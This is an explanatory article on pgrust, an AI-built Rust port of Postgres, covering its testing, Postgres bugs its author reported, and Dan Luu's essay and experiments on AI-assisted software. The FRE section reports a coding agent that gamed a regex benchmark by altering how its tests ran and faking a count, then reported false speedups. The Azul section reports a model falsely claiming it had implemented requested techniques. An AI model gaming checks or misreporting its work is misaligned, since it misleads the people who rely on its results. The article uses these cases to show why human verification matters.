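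Malis hasn't said what the compiler alone cost. The first four versions of pgrust cost just over $100,000, and in August he said he was putting hundreds of thousands of dollars into the project. That is more than most people could spend on an experiment, though it would pay for only a few experienced database engineers for a year. The best evidence for his argument may be that he and Seibel replaced the first compiler with one that worked on three platforms less than three months after the release of v0.2. A team that had spent years writing the first compiler by hand would have found the replacement much harder to justify.

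## Testing beyond the regression suite and the bugs found in Postgres

By the release of v0.2, Malis and Seibel had changed a lot of the code that had passed the regression suite in June. Malis says the next release, v0.3, was about "smashing bugs" and proving that pgrust was compatible with Postgres. It came out between the end of July and the release of v0.4-beta on October 22. Malis and Seibel were still developing pgrust in private and publishing large monthly releases, so outsiders couldn't follow individual fixes. Since v0.4-beta, they have put each change in the public repository as soon as it is ready.

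Malis's post on v0.4-beta doesn't give the number of bugs they fixed for v0.3 or describe the tests. The bugs he found in Postgres itself are much better documented. He began reporting them to the Postgres developers at the end of July, and Luu cites five of them as a reason to take pgrust seriously.

### Comparing two databases

When Malis announced the regression result in June, he wrote that Postgres's behavior would stay the "oracle", which in testing means the source of the right answers. With an oracle, testers don't have to write down the expected output of each test. They can send any query to both databases and compare the results, a method called differential testing. The queries can come from a random generator or a company's logs, so testers can run far more than the 46,000 in the regression suite.

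Suppose pgrust reports an error for a query and Postgres returns a negative number. At least one of them is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which, so someone has to work out the right answer. Usually the mistake will be in pgrust, the newer program. Sometimes it will be an old Postgres bug that nobody had noticed because there had been nothing to compare Postgres with.

Some differences are harmless, such as a different row order or a different result from a query for the current time. A tester has to filter these out, for example by sorting the rows before comparing them, without hiding real errors.

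Mistakes that both databases share are harder to catch. The agents translated pgrust from Postgres's code, so a mistake in Postgres's logic is probably also in pgrust, and both will return the same wrong answer. Differential testing is therefore most useful for the parts that Malis and Seibel redesigned, such as the Gravity query engine and the column format.

### Kani and Antithesis

Malis discussed compatibility testing on *pgrust*, an episode of the podcast Postgres FM. The show notes link to two tools that look for errors in other ways.

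Kani is a model checker for Rust. A programmer states a property, such as "this function never reads past the end of the list", and Kani checks it for every possible input up to a set size, whereas an ordinary test tries only a few chosen inputs. This suits small pieces of unsafe code, where the Rust compiler can't give its usual guarantees. Kani would be impractical for a whole database, and because it analyzes Rust, it can't check the machine code that Gravity generates while pgrust is running.

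Antithesis is a commercial service that runs a program inside a simulated computer. It controls the timing of everything in the simulation and causes faults such as crashes and lost network connections. If the program fails, Antithesis can replay the run exactly. This would help with timing errors like the one in pgrust-og's storage code.

Malis mentions neither tool in his v0.4-beta post, and there is no statement in the show notes that he has used either, so they are best treated as ideas. The only testing he has reported is the regression and isolation suites and the compatibility work for v0.3, which he hasn't described in detail.

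### Five bug reports

On August 1, Malis (2026) told the Postgres developers in *BUG #19594* that it was his ninth bug in a couple of days. He was about 10 percent of the way through the code and expected to find a lot more. He also asked whether submitting the bugs differently would make things easier for them.

These are the five that Luu cites:

| Bug | Part of Postgres | Reported | Fix in version 18.6 |
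|---|---|---|---|
| #19586 | Dividing amounts of money | July 29 | Yes |
| #19594 | Cache of date formats | August 1 | Not listed |
| #19595 | Dictionary loader | August 2 | Yes |
| #19597 | SP-GiST index | August 2 | Not listed |
| #19600 | Password hashing in pgcrypto | August 3 | Not listed |

Other developers posted a patch for each bug within a day. The last column is based on PostgreSQL's *Release Notes* (2026) for version 18.6, which came out on August 13. That was 10 to 15 days after the reports, so a missing fix doesn't mean the developers had rejected it.

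### Money and dictionary files

Postgres's money type stores an amount as a whole number of cents in 64 bits. The lowest amount it can hold is −92,233,720,368,547,758.08, and the highest is 92,233,720,368,547,758.07. Dividing the lowest amount by −1 should therefore give a result one cent too large to store.

In *BUG #19586*, Malis (2026) showed that the outcome depended on the processor. On Intel and AMD processors, Postgres reported a floating-point error, which was misleading because the calculation uses whole numbers. On ARM processors, it returned the original negative amount without an error. Postgres's developers had added overflow checks to the money type in 2024 but missed this division. For ordinary whole numbers, Postgres already gave the right error, "bigint out of range".

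Andrey Rachitskiy wrote a patch, and David Rowley (2026) announced in *Re: BUG #19586* on August 4 that it had been committed. According to the commit message, Rachitskiy's *Fix missing money overflow checks for INT64_MIN / -1*, the old code could at worst cause a crash.

The dictionary bug involved three memory errors. Postgres's text search can use dictionary files made for spell-checkers, which list words and rules for their endings. Malis (2026), in *BUG #19595*, found that a faulty file could make the loader do the following:

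- write past the end of a list, because the loader reserved space for the rules but not for the marker that ends the list;
- read memory that it had never filled, if a line that should name a rule was missing;
- follow an empty pointer and crash, if the file announced more entries than it contained.

He first sent this to Postgres's security team. Tom Lane, one of the project's most senior developers, asked him to post it publicly because Postgres treats dictionary files as trusted. An ordinary user can tell Postgres to load a dictionary but can't put the file on the server. The most realistic danger was a corrupt or malicious dictionary from a third party.

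Rachitskiy again wrote the patch, and Lane added the fix to Postgres about 16 hours after the public report. In the commit message, *Fix memory-safety bugs in the ispell/hunspell dictionary loader* (2026), Lane writes that none of the errors was likely to occur with real dictionary files, which explains why nobody had reported them before. Lane left out Rachitskiy's tests because they would have installed deliberately broken files as sample data.

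The report led other people to look at the same code. Alexander Lakhin found a crash that could happen when memory ran out, and Lane fixed that too. Ewan Young found a bug, about ten years old, that made Postgres silently stop splitting compound words if one line came too late in a dictionary file. A search for "ball" then no longer found a document containing the Norwegian word "footballklubber". A later report by Lakhin was a false alarm, but it took several messages to establish that the failure could only happen in Lakhin's modified test program.

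Rust would have exposed most of these mistakes. A Rust program stops with an error if it divides the lowest 64-bit number by −1 or indexes past the end of a list. The compiler rejects safe code that reads a variable before giving it a value, and it makes programmers handle pointers that might be empty. A safe Rust translation of these functions would probably have behaved differently from the C, so comparing the two on the right input could have revealed the bugs.

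### A password hash that breaks a backup

pgcrypto is an extension that comes with Postgres and provides encryption functions. One of them, `crypt()`, turns a password into a hash, a scrambled form from which it is hard to recover the password. The user also supplies a salt, some extra text that makes identical passwords produce different hashes.

The oldest method in `crypt()` copies the first two bytes of the salt into the result. In *BUG #19600*, Malis (2026) used a salt that began with a euro sign, which takes three bytes in UTF-8, the usual encoding for text. The result started with only the first two of those bytes, so it wasn't valid text.

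Postgres normally rejects such bytes, but it accepted them from `crypt()` and stored them in a table. Converting the stored value to upper case then failed, and so did reloading the table from an export. Someone could therefore make a backup without any warning and discover the problem only when restoring it.

Users who follow the documentation are safe because it tells them to create the salt with a function that produces only plain characters. Postgres's developers had earlier fixed the same kind of problem in pgcrypto's decryption functions but not in `crypt()`. Rachitskiy replied the same day with a patch that makes `crypt()` check its result, and praised Malis's "really impressive productivity" (*Re: BUG #19600*, 2026).

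### The wrong label in a cache

The other two bugs are mistakes in logic, which Rust's compiler can't detect.

Postgres uses patterns to read and write dates and times. `HH24MI`, for example, means two digits for the hour followed by two for the minutes. Interpreting a pattern takes some work, so each connection keeps a cache of up to 20 that it has already interpreted. Most functions are lenient about what a pattern may contain. JSONPath, a language for finding values inside JSON documents, follows a stricter standard, so each cache entry is labeled with its mode, lenient or standard.

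When the cache is full, Postgres reuses the oldest entry. It replaced the pattern but forgot to replace the label. In Malis's example, the entry changed like this:

```
Before:  HH24MI    interpreted as standard    labeled standard
After:   HH24zMI   interpreted as lenient     labeled standard
```

In a new connection, JSONPath rejected the pattern `HH24zMI` because the standard doesn't allow a "z" between the hour and the minutes. Malis then filled the cache with 20 other patterns, starting with `HH24MI` in standard mode, and used `HH24zMI` in a lenient function. When he repeated the JSONPath query, Postgres found the mislabeled entry and accepted the pattern, so the query's result depended on what the connection had done before.

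In *Re: BUG #19594* (2026), Rachitskiy agreed with the analysis less than two hours later and traced the mistake to a change from 2019. The patch sets the label when Postgres reuses an entry and adds a test.

A tester would be very unlikely to hit this bug by comparing the results of random queries. They would have to fill the cache in the right order within one connection and then use the same pattern in both modes. Even then, Postgres and a faithful translation would give the same wrong answer.

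### The impossible case

SP-GiST is a type of index that can speed up searches for points on a map. It divides the map into four quarters around a center, then divides each quarter again, and so on. To add a point, Postgres has to decide which quarter it belongs in. It compares the vertical positions of the point, *a*, and the center, *b*, allowing a tolerance of one millionth:

```
above:   a > b + 0.000001
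below:   a + 0.000001 < b
level:   the difference between a and b is at most 0.000001
```

With exact arithmetic, one of these is always true. But a computer stores a decimal number in a fixed number of bits, so there are gaps between the numbers it can represent, and the gaps get wider as the numbers get larger. Just below 2^34 (17,179,869,184), the gap is about 1.9 millionths.

*BUG #19597* (Malis, 2026) sets *a* to that number and *b* to the closest number below it that the computer can store. They are 1.9 millionths apart, so Postgres doesn't treat them as level. It also finds that the point isn't below the center, because *a* is larger than *b*. To check whether the point is above the center, Postgres adds one millionth to *b*. The result is slightly closer to *a* than to *b*, so the computer rounds it up to exactly *a*. Since *a* isn't greater than itself, Postgres concludes that the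 point isn't above the center either.

The programmer had assumed that this couldn't happen, so Postgres reported "getQuadrant: impossible case" and didn't add the point, though the server kept running. To trigger the bug, Malis had to insert 4,000 identical points so that their average, which Postgres uses as the center, would have exactly the right value.

Lakhin had already triggered this message in *BUG #18835* with a coordinate of NaN ("not a number"), after finding the problem with SQLsmith, a program that generates random queries. Malis showed that ordinary numbers could cause it too.

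Ayush Tiwari reproduced the bug within three hours and proposed using exact comparisons when none of the three conditions is true (*Re: BUG #19597*, 2026). Pierre Forstmann tested that patch on August 18 and found that it worked (*Re: BUG #19597*, 2026). The bug was still in the development version of Postgres at that point.

Kani could find this kind of bug. A programmer could use it to check whether one of the three conditions is always true, and it would look for a counterexample among all the numbers the computer can represent.

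### What the bugs say about pgrust

In his reports, Malis gives a short way to reproduce each bug and explains the cause, usually down to the line of code. For pgcrypto, he also includes similar cases that work properly. At least one other developer reproduced, fixed or agreed with each of the five. These replies suggest that he didn't waste the developers' time by sending in nine bugs in a few days.

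The bugs are also obscure. Triggering one requires an extremely large money value, a faulty dictionary, an unusual salt, a particular sequence of date patterns or a coordinate above 17 billion. This is expected in a program as widely used as Postgres, because users will have already run into most of the common bugs. If the rest of the code had bugs at the same rate as the first 10 percent, Malis would find about 90, though he may have started with the parts most likely to have them.

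It isn't clear that Malis found the bugs by testing pgrust, which is how Luu describes it. None of the five bug reports mentions pgrust or a difference between it and Postgres. Malis's remark about being 10 percent of the way through the code suggests that he, or more likely his agents, looked for mistakes by reading the Postgres source. Several reports also cite lines in the source of version 18.3, the version pgrust reproduces. The cache and SP-GiST bugs would have been very hard to find without reading the source.

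This matters because reading Postgres's code shows how careful Malis is but is little evidence of whether pgrust works. A list of the differences he found between the two databases and the mistakes he corrected in pgrust would be better evidence. It is also unclear from the reports whether pgrust had the same five bugs. If it did, Malis had to decide whether compatibility required keeping them, since fixing a bug before Postgres does would make pgrust's answers differ from those of the reference it is tested against.

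Other people also used AI to find bugs in Postgres in 2026, some of them much more serious. The release notes for version 18.6 credit Ben Morris, working with Claude and Anthropic, with finding three security problems, including one found with the Postgres developer Peter Geoghegan that could let an attacker read the server's memory and run any code on the server. The notes also thank Amy Burnett of OpenAI Codex Security for reporting three problems. PostgreSQL's *Release Notes* (2026) for version 18.7 again thanks OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs, along with the security firm Ada Logics, which worked with Claude.

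In a post listed in Planet PostgreSQL's *Latest Blog Posts* (2026), Feng counts 52 security flaws and more than 140 other bugs that the developers fixed in the November releases, and discusses how continuous AI auditing is affecting old C programs. The bugs credited to these audits were found without rewriting Postgres. Malis's work on pgrust gave him a reason to read through the code and has led to fixes, but other auditors might have soon found the same bugs.

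### When fsync fails

A database can answer every query correctly and still lose data when something goes wrong with the disk. The Postgres FM notes link to the best-known example, a 2018 mailing-list thread known as "fsyncgate". In it, the developer Craig Ringer reported that Postgres could lose data after confirming to users that it was safe.

Postgres first records each change in its log and updates the table files later. It periodically calls fsync to force those files onto the disk. Once that succeeds, it can delete the part of the log it no longer needs. If fsync reported an error, Postgres would try again.

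The second attempt could succeed without saving anything. When Linux failed to write some data to the disk, it reported the error once and then marked the data as already written. The next fsync had nothing left to do, so it reported success. Postgres then deleted the log entries it could have used to repair the table, even though the disk still had the old version.

The Postgres developers had assumed for about 20 years that it was safe to retry fsync after it failed. In early 2019 they changed Postgres so that, by default, it stops as soon as fsync fails and restores the data from the log. The regression suite couldn't have caught the problem, because the disk doesn't fail during the tests. Comparing Postgres with a translation wouldn't have helped either, since both would have had the same bug.

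pgrust is based on a version that includes the 2019 change, so the code that the agents translated should handle this correctly if they translated it faithfully. The column format is a greater risk, because Malis and Seibel wrote it themselves. It has to write its changes to the log in the right order, recover them after a crash, and respond properly when the disk reports an error.

To check that confirmed changes survive a power failure, a tester has to cut the power, or use a simulated disk that loses everything the database hasn't forced onto it, and then verify that every confirmed change is still there. Killing the pgrust process in the middle of a transaction isn't enough, because the operating system still has the data in memory and will write it to the disk later. Even a database that never called fsync could pass that test. Malis's v0.4-beta post doesn't report a power-loss test,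 real or simulated.

Postgres itself still has trouble with data corruption. Its release notes for 18.7 advise users not to trust their existing incremental backups, which save only what has changed since the last backup, because the developers found several ways these could become corrupt. The notes also warn of several bugs that could damage indexes. If Postgres's developers are still finding such problems after decades, ruling them out in pgrust will take more than a few months of testing.

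### Keeping up with Postgres

The June version of pgrust reproduced Postgres 18.3. By November 12, Postgres's developers had released 18.4, 18.6, 18.7 and a second release candidate of version 19, so someone has to review the changes and decide which ones pgrust needs.

Rust makes some of Postgres's security fixes unnecessary. Version 18.6 fixed a bug in which a long time zone abbreviation made Postgres write past the end of its memory, which attackers could use to run their own code. Safe Rust would have stopped with an error. But the same release also fixed several missing permission checks and a mistake that could let an attacker slip SQL commands into a backup file. A faithful translation of 18.3 would have those flaws too. They become more dangerous once Postgres publishes the fixes, because attackers can study the fixes and try the same attacks on pgrust.

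Some fixes are also large. The first fix in the notes for 18.7 deals with changing the structure of a data type while queries are using it, and it links to 28 commits. Where Malis and Seibel have redesigned pgrust, there may be no corresponding code to change, and they have to work out whether pgrust has the same problem in another form.

### Extensions and responsibility

pgrust doesn't support existing Postgres extensions, which also limits who can use it. A company that stores maps with PostGIS can't switch until someone ports that extension.

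Companies also need to know who will help when something breaks. Postgres comes without a warranty, so nobody is legally obliged to fix it. But it has a security team and regular releases for several versions, and many firms sell support for it. This can work well. After Malis's reports, five people who hadn't found the bugs wrote, tested or committed the fixes, some within hours.

Malis and Seibel ask pgrust's users to report problems on GitHub. They know the project well and have agents to help, but the two of them are responsible for around 2 million lines of code, most of which they haven't read. If a customer's data is damaged, they may be the only people who can work out why.

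For now, Malis recommends using pgrust for tests or on analytical replicas rather than taking that risk. These replicas are copies of a database that a company uses for reports, while ordinary Postgres keeps the original. A user can then check a suspicious answer against Postgres and replace the copy if pgrust damages it. Malis thanks the early users Kanu, PGX and Folio for building with pgrust, but doesn't say whether any of them relies on it for important data.

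## Dan Luu's argument for more ambitious software

Early in 2026 Malis began showing Luu things he had made with AI and telling him that "we should be more ambitious with the software we build". Luu used the sentence as the title of his October essay. The essay is informal and moves quickly between examples, but its argument comes down to this:

1. Almost all AI-made rewrites are bad, so people who don't know Malis have good reason to dismiss pgrust.
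2. Other people's bad projects don't stop a builder from making a good one. Someone who does a reasonable job of testing and benchmarking can end up with software that is good enough to use.
3. AI has greatly cut the time and specialist knowledge that difficult software takes.
4. So people can now build software that used to be too big to attempt.

pgrust is the main example in *We should be more ambitious with the software we build*, and most of the others are small projects of Luu's own. He cites the five Postgres bugs as a sign that Malis tests thoroughly, and he thinks the attempt will have improved Postgres for good even if pgrust never succeeds. The makers' account of their testing supports him. They have run the C and Rust versions of individual functions on millions of inputs to see whether the results match. After covering about 15 percent of the program, they had found around 20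 bugs in Postgres, including the SP-GiST one, and around 100 in pgrust. So they do look hard for mistakes, including their own.

### Why outsiders dismiss pgrust

Whenever Luu sees pgrust discussed on a news site, most commenters dismiss it as AI-generated garbage. He thinks this is understandable, because nobody has time to look into every project like it. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Luu points out that someone can spend seconds generating something that takes other people minutes or hours to understand. He used to examine most of the performance claims he came across. Now there are so many that he assumes they are misleading unless he has some reason to believe them. He has tried having AI models check the claims, but they were often quite wrong.

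He therefore relies on who made the project. This saves time but helps only readers who know the maker, and he accepts that his rule will sometimes be wrong.

### "Can" and "should"

Luu would have written "can" where Malis says "should". Malis was speaking casually, and Luu guesses that he might choose "can" in a published post. Malis had already done so. In *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, Luu quotes an earlier passage where Malis writes that with AI "we can be more ambitious about the type of software we build".

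Luu is mainly interested in what has become possible, and he tells readers not to make much of the difference between what people can build and what they should build. But the difference affects how much he has to prove. One working database is enough to show that people can build a new one. To show that they should, he would also have to show that somebody needs it, that it is worth the money and the maintenance, and that the builders had no better use for their time.

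When costs fall, some work that wasn't worth doing becomes worth doing. When Luu worked on processors and search engines, he often had to decide whether an optimization that would gain perhaps 2 percent was worth several days of someone's time to verify. Suppose such an optimization would save a company $5,000 a year but take $20,000 worth of an engineer's time to build and check. The company would probably skip it. Luu roughly estimates that AI has made some of this work a thousand times cheaper. If the cost of this optimization fell that much, to $20, the company should obviously go ahead.

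### A regex engine that cheated

Luu chose his recent projects after hearing that OpenAI would run its best models on hardware from Cerebras, a company whose chips run language models unusually fast. He looked at which tasks on his computer would become bottlenecks if the model became 10 to 100 times faster. The main candidates were compiling Rust, the operating system's file handling, and ripgrep, which coding agents constantly use to search code.

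ripgrep searches for patterns with a regular expression engine, so Luu had an agent write a new one, called FRE. He left GPT-5.6 Sol running in a loop for a month with almost no supervision. Its job was to improve FRE's score on rebar, a large public benchmark for such engines, without overfitting, which means tuning the program so closely to the benchmark that it gets no better at anything else. After a month, the agent reported that FRE was 1.4 times as fast as Rust's regex library, which Luu calls the fastest general-purpose engine there is.

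He then tried FRE on ripgrep's own benchmark, which the agent hadn't worked on. FRE was 10 times slower than the Rust library there, and some searches took so long that he gave up waiting. Next he told the agent that he was also judging it on hidden tests, which worked better than telling it not to overfit. FRE ended up 2.4 times slower on the hidden tests overall, and four times slower on the ones Luu thought were important.

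The original score was also wrong. The agent had changed how the rebar tests ran, which let FRE take shortcuts that the other engines couldn't. Luu fixed this, let the agent continue, and found more cheating. In one test, FRE was supposed to count the matches in a text, but it returned the right number without reading the text.

| When | Speed the agent reported | Speed after Luu's fixes |
|---|---|---|
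| After a month | 1.4 times faster than Rust's library | 1.5 times slower |
| A few hours later | 1.28 times faster | 1.4 times slower |
| After another night | 1.5 times faster | He stopped checking |

Luu had left out the usual safeguards on purpose, to see what would happen. The result partly supports his argument, because a few minutes of typing got him an engine that, after the first round of fixes, was still twice as fast on rebar as RE2, a well-known engine. A person would have needed to know about string matching, compilers and processor instructions to write it. But Luu sees no reason to use FRE instead of a well-tested library that is faster. The experiment also shows how much depends on the builder benchmarking reasonably well. Luu found each batch of problems in a minute or two, but he had to know to look for them.

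### A slightly faster ripgrep

FRE has a mode that compiles a pattern into machine code before searching. Compiling can take several seconds, so this mode only helps with long searches. Luu had an agent build a version of ripgrep that starts with the normal matcher, compiles the pattern in another thread, and switches to the compiled pattern when it's ready. This took a few minutes of Luu's time.

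He tested it on searches that Codex had run on his laptop. A few very simple ones ran two to four times faster. On a more representative set that he had held back for testing, the gain was about 7 percent, which would cut a one-minute search to 56 seconds. Luu cares about long searches because his agents run many of them. About one search in a hundred took nearly a minute or more, and the longest took almost two hours.

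In a separate experiment, an agent tuned the ordinary FRE engine to Luu's own search history. After one round, the engine was 2 percent faster than standard ripgrep on searches not used in the tuning, and it was still improving. In the October essay, Luu describes FRE as an engine he can adjust to beat general-purpose libraries on any workload he cares about. His published results are much more modest and come from only one person's searches. He aimed to spend about half an hour writing each post, and he warns that the posts are more likely than usual to contain errors.

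Luu gives no measurements for his faster version of Rust. He says the improvement was huge for builds from scratch and moderate for rebuilds after a change. It would have been larger if he had been willing to maintain his own copy of the compiler's front end. For file handling, he got a big improvement by switching from a Mac to Linux, which required no new software.

Luu estimates that these projects took a low single-digit number of hours of his time in total, and that without AI they would have taken him a year or more. In his July 2026 post *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, he explains why the speedup of several hundred times implied by such estimates means little. He compares it to a driver who covers 20,000 miles a year claiming to have saved 6,000 hours by not walking, when nobody would have walked that far. Luu wouldn't have spent a year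 on a slightly faster ripgrep either, especially since he thinks a text index would solve the problem better. So AI didn't save him a year, but it reduced the work enough for him to try the project, which is all his conclusion requires.

### An Azul program in 20 hours

Luu's most impressive project is a program that plays Azul, a board game in which players collect colored tiles and fill in a grid. He started it with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 when he knew nothing about game-playing programs. After he had spent about five hours on it, the program was better than any human, and after about 20 it appeared to be the strongest Azul program. Luu quotes the game's world champion, who thought the program was probably the stronger player. The champion said that a real test would require slow games and saw no chance of beating the program with limited time.

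Speed explains much of the strength of Luu's program, because a faster program can consider more moves. Luu found that each doubling in speed was worth about 100 points of Elo, the rating system used in chess. By the usual formula, a player who is 100 points ahead should score about 64 percent against the weaker player. A program that is eight times as fast gains about 300 points, enough to score about 85 percent. Luu's program runs on several processor cores, while the strongest earlier program, described in its maker's thesis, used only one. Luu estimates that he spent about a hundredth as much time on his program as went into the earlier one.

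He had to give the models a lot of direction. Looking back, he says every approach GPT suggested was bad and couldn't have worked. If he named a technique from a research paper, GPT would often write something that superficially resembled it and report that it had done what he asked. He had to learn enough about each technique to catch this, which took a good deal of his time.

Luu also had to decide what to measure, because a program can learn to beat every earlier version of itself, and seem to gain 1,000 or 2,000 points, without getting any better against opponents who play differently. At one stage, his program nearly always began in the second column of the grid. He had some training games swap the columns partway through. Lowering the value the program placed on the second column would also have stopped the habit, but would have left its cause in place. The program learned from the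 swapped games that a nearly full column is worth finishing wherever it is, and gradually applied this to earlier moves. It then opened in different columns and played better overall.

Gabriel Cangussu has since written a program that easily beats Luu's. As far as Luu can tell, it took much less time. Cangussu used Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, which Luu says understand this kind of program much better than the GPT models of a year earlier. Luu doesn't say how many hours Cangussu spent or give any game results. Cangussu could also test against Luu's program, a very strong opponent, whereas Luu had complained that no superhuman program was available to him.

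Even so, the comparison fits Luu's own experience. When he gave Fable 5 the task without guidance in the summer, it made the same bad suggestions as older models. But after 15 to 20 corrections, it could work effectively on its own, which Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not do.

### Software that works for one person

Luu says his search and compiler projects are at a "works for me" level. Such a program only has to do what its maker needs, on the maker's own computer. His example in the July post is an online version of the card game Scout, which he made to play with his friends. It took him seconds to request. His standard is that they don't run into bugs during a game, and he doesn't promise that it will work for anyone else. A program like this may have more bugs than a commercial one and still suit its maker better, as long as the bugs are in parts the maker doesn't use.

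A product has to work for strangers, who will use it in ways its maker never thought of. Luu writes that bringing his projects up to that standard would take a lot more work, and he expects AI to speed up that work by a smaller factor.

pgrust can't stop at the lower standard, because Malis wants companies to trust it with their data. It has taken six months and well over $100,000 so far, and it is still experimental. Luu's few hours are therefore a poor guide to what a product costs. They are better evidence that people will start making tools for themselves that they would never have considered before.

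### Why Luu rejects the claim that software is solved

When a new model comes out, Luu finds that it can do more things at the first attempt, so he moves on to harder ones, where it does poorly again. He had to do this with his own tests of coding agents, because an earlier task was too easy for GPT-6 Astra. His experience is nothing like that of some people, who report with each new model that everything now just works and that software is solved.

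Luu says that his work gets further from "it just works" with each more capable model. Models' ability to write programs has grown faster than their ability to check them without a lot of help. For example, Malis couldn't check the machine code produced by his first JIT compiler by reading it. Builders spend more of their time on checking as their projects get more ambitious.

Armin Ronacher, who has programmed in Rust for many years, describes the same increase in ambition in *Fast and Hard Code* (2026). He isn't sure how far programming is solved, but he sees people using agents to work with much harder technology than before, such as custom network drivers and old computing hardware, and some of the results impress him. He also sees more projects in Rust and Zig, languages that many programmers used to avoid because they are hard to learn. He writes that people can use an agent to work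 on a performance problem without knowing the tricks themselves, though knowledge helps greatly.

### Trusting Malis

In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Luu writes that he would trust pgrust's makers not to do anything shady with their benchmarks because Malis is involved, though he hasn't looked into the details of what they are optimizing. Milovidov has challenged them on this point.

Luu's experience with FRE shows why someone has to check the code and the benchmark even when the maker is honest. He told his agent not to overfit, and it cheated anyway. If he had published its first result, he would have unintentionally made a false claim. Agents write pgrust's code too, so Malis could have published a misleading number in good faith.

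Special code for particular queries, one of the things Milovidov alleges, isn't always bad. Malis told Luu that such optimizations are now so easy to create that he could look at a customer's workload and add whatever it needs. Marc Brooker of Amazon also thinks that software fitted to one workload is a very likely outcome. A company that runs the same 43 queries all day would benefit from a database made for them, but on ClickBench the same code would make the results misleading for everyone else.

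### Who "we" are

Luu says he knows nothing about regular expressions, compilers or string matching, but he has written microcode for processors, tested processor designs and worked on the search index for Bing, where a colleague had built several compilers into the code. He has also published on performance and measurement for more than a decade.

Luu seems inconsistent about how much expertise matters. In *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, he writes that anyone who can type a few sentences can now do performance work that used to require rare skills. But he adds in a footnote that a person, or a set of written instructions, still has to set up the benchmarks for the agent. In July he had written that AI seems to help people more when they are already experts at what they're doing, which he hadn't expected. Max Bittker, who runs a startup that builds training environments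 for AI models, suggested to him that models are good at producing counterfeits, which experts can tell from the real thing.

These statements are consistent if checking the work is now the scarce skill. With Azul, Luu didn't know the subject but knew how to find out whether a change had helped. Malis knew both his subject and how to test it, and he still lost weeks to crates that looked fine individually but didn't fit together. More people could now do what either of them did, but fewer than Luu's "anyone" suggests.

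### The projects that failed

All of Luu's examples worked, at least to some degree. He says in the July post that he picks problems that suit his way of working, and he runs many more experiments than he writes up, so readers can't tell how often his projects fail. He thinks almost all AI-made rewrites in general are bad.

He answers that builders needn't worry about this, because they can choose to test properly. His argument works as a claim about what is possible, since one good rewrite is enough to show that people can make one, however many others fail. But it doesn't help someone with $100,000 to spend estimate the odds of getting a good rewrite, because many people who made bad ones probably thought they were testing well enough.

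pgrust could easily have ended up among the failures. If Malis had given up after the third version, it would have been one more rewrite that never worked, and Luu would have had to find another main example.

### Ports and new designs

Feng's objection that pgrust is a translation also applies to Luu's argument, because copying a large program is less ambitious than his title suggests.

Several of Luu's own projects are open to the same objection. Luu could check FRE against Rust's library, the new ripgrep against the old one, and the faster Rust against the standard compiler, because the existing programs gave the right answers. Luu had no superhuman Azul program to copy, but the game's rules determine who has won. A new kind of database would have neither an existing program to match nor fixed rules, so its makers would have to decide what it should do before they could test it.

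Laurence Tratt, who commented on the essay before Luu published it, describes a difficulty that would affect such a project. In *Local Reasoning for Global Properties*, Tratt (2026) finds that AI often writes very good individual functions but struggles with code that requires an understanding of the whole program. For example, it commonly adds unnecessary checks. If a function checks for a missing value that no other part of the program ever sends, the next reader will assume that the value can be missing and allow for it elsewhere. Ten independent checks of this kind imply 1,024 possible combinations of present and missing values, even if only one ever occurs.

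pgrust's agents could take the overall structure from Postgres. In a completely new design, the builder would have to supply it and keep the agents to it. Tratt thinks that models may soon overcome the problem. If they don't, he suggests, new programming languages might help by letting a programmer, or an agent, establish facts about a whole program by looking at one small part of it.

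## Luu's experiments on how well coding agents test their own work

Luu's case for ambitious software depends on builders testing it properly, and many builders leave the testing to the agents that wrote the code. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, published in September 2026, Luu measured how well agents test code when someone with no testing expertise just names a technique for them to use.

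The agents had to implement Zstd, a widely used format for compressing data, in Rust. They worked from its official specification, had no internet access, and never saw the tests Luu used to score them. One version of the prompt gave only the task, and 25 others added a short instruction, such as "Use test-driven development" or "Use QuickCheck". Luu also tried four skills. He ran each of the 30 versions 80 times at medium effort and 80 times at xhigh, a higher setting that made the average run cost more. All 4,800 runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex.

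Some instructions called for ordinary tests, where a programmer writes an input and the expected output. In test-driven development (TDD), the programmer writes a test that fails, then writes the code that makes it pass. Other instructions called for random inputs. A fuzzer sends a program large numbers of them, often just to see whether it crashes. *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?* (Keles, 2026) explains that in property-based testing, the tester states a general fact, such as that adding two numbers in either order gives the same result, and checks whether it holds for random inputs. For Zstd, one such property is that compressing a file and then decompressing it returns the original. QuickCheck, proptest and Hegel are libraries for this kind of testing. Still other instructions called for formal methods, such as Verus, Lean 4 and Kani, which use proofs or exhaustive checks to cover every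 possible case.

### Six predictions and a flat result

Luu wrote down these predictions before he looked at the results:

| Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|
| TDD will do poorly | 55% |
| Formal methods will not do better than the rest | 52% |
| "Make no mistakes" will not beat the default | 95% |
| ECC's Rust testing skill will not do better than the rest | 65% |
| Hegel's official skill will not do better than the rest | 65% |
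| The skill from the security firm Trail of Bits will not do better than the rest | 55% |

Luu counts all six predictions as correct. Most of them would come true together if naming a technique generally doesn't help, so getting all six right is less impressive than it looks. "Make no mistakes" and two of the formal tools scored slightly higher than the default, but Luu saw little reason to think the instructions had caused this. He also made two guesses that he didn't register, and both were wrong. He expected Lean to do well among the formal methods and a skill he wrote himself to be mediocre.

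On average, the agents' programs passed every hidden test in about 63 percent of runs at medium effort and 77 percent at xhigh. No instruction did much better than the others. In Luu's ranking of the 30 versions, the default came ninth and TDD came 24th.

Luu warns readers not to take the exact order seriously, and a rough calculation supports him. If every version had the same 63 percent chance of success, a score based on 80 runs would typically be off by about five percentage points, and the luckiest of 30 identical versions would usually score about 11 points above the average. The ranking is therefore much better evidence that the instructions made little difference than that any one of them is best.

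At xhigh, the programs generally passed the tests the agents had written, but almost a quarter failed at least one of Luu's tests.

### Tests that cannot catch the bug

Zstd stores some of its data as strings of bits that a program has to read backward, starting from the end. Agents often got this wrong, and Luu found that their tests missed it because the test data was a palindrome. Suppose an agent writes a decoder that reads forward and tests it with four bits:

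| Stored bits | Correct decoder | Faulty decoder | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1001 | 1001 | 1001 | Pass |
| 1101 | 1011 | 1101 | Fail |

In one run, the agent identified the bit order as a risk, worked out the right answer separately, audited its code and wrote a test for the bit order. Its program was still wrong, and the test couldn't catch a bit-order error because it used a palindrome. Bits such as 1001 are the same in both directions, so the test passes whichever way the decoder reads them.

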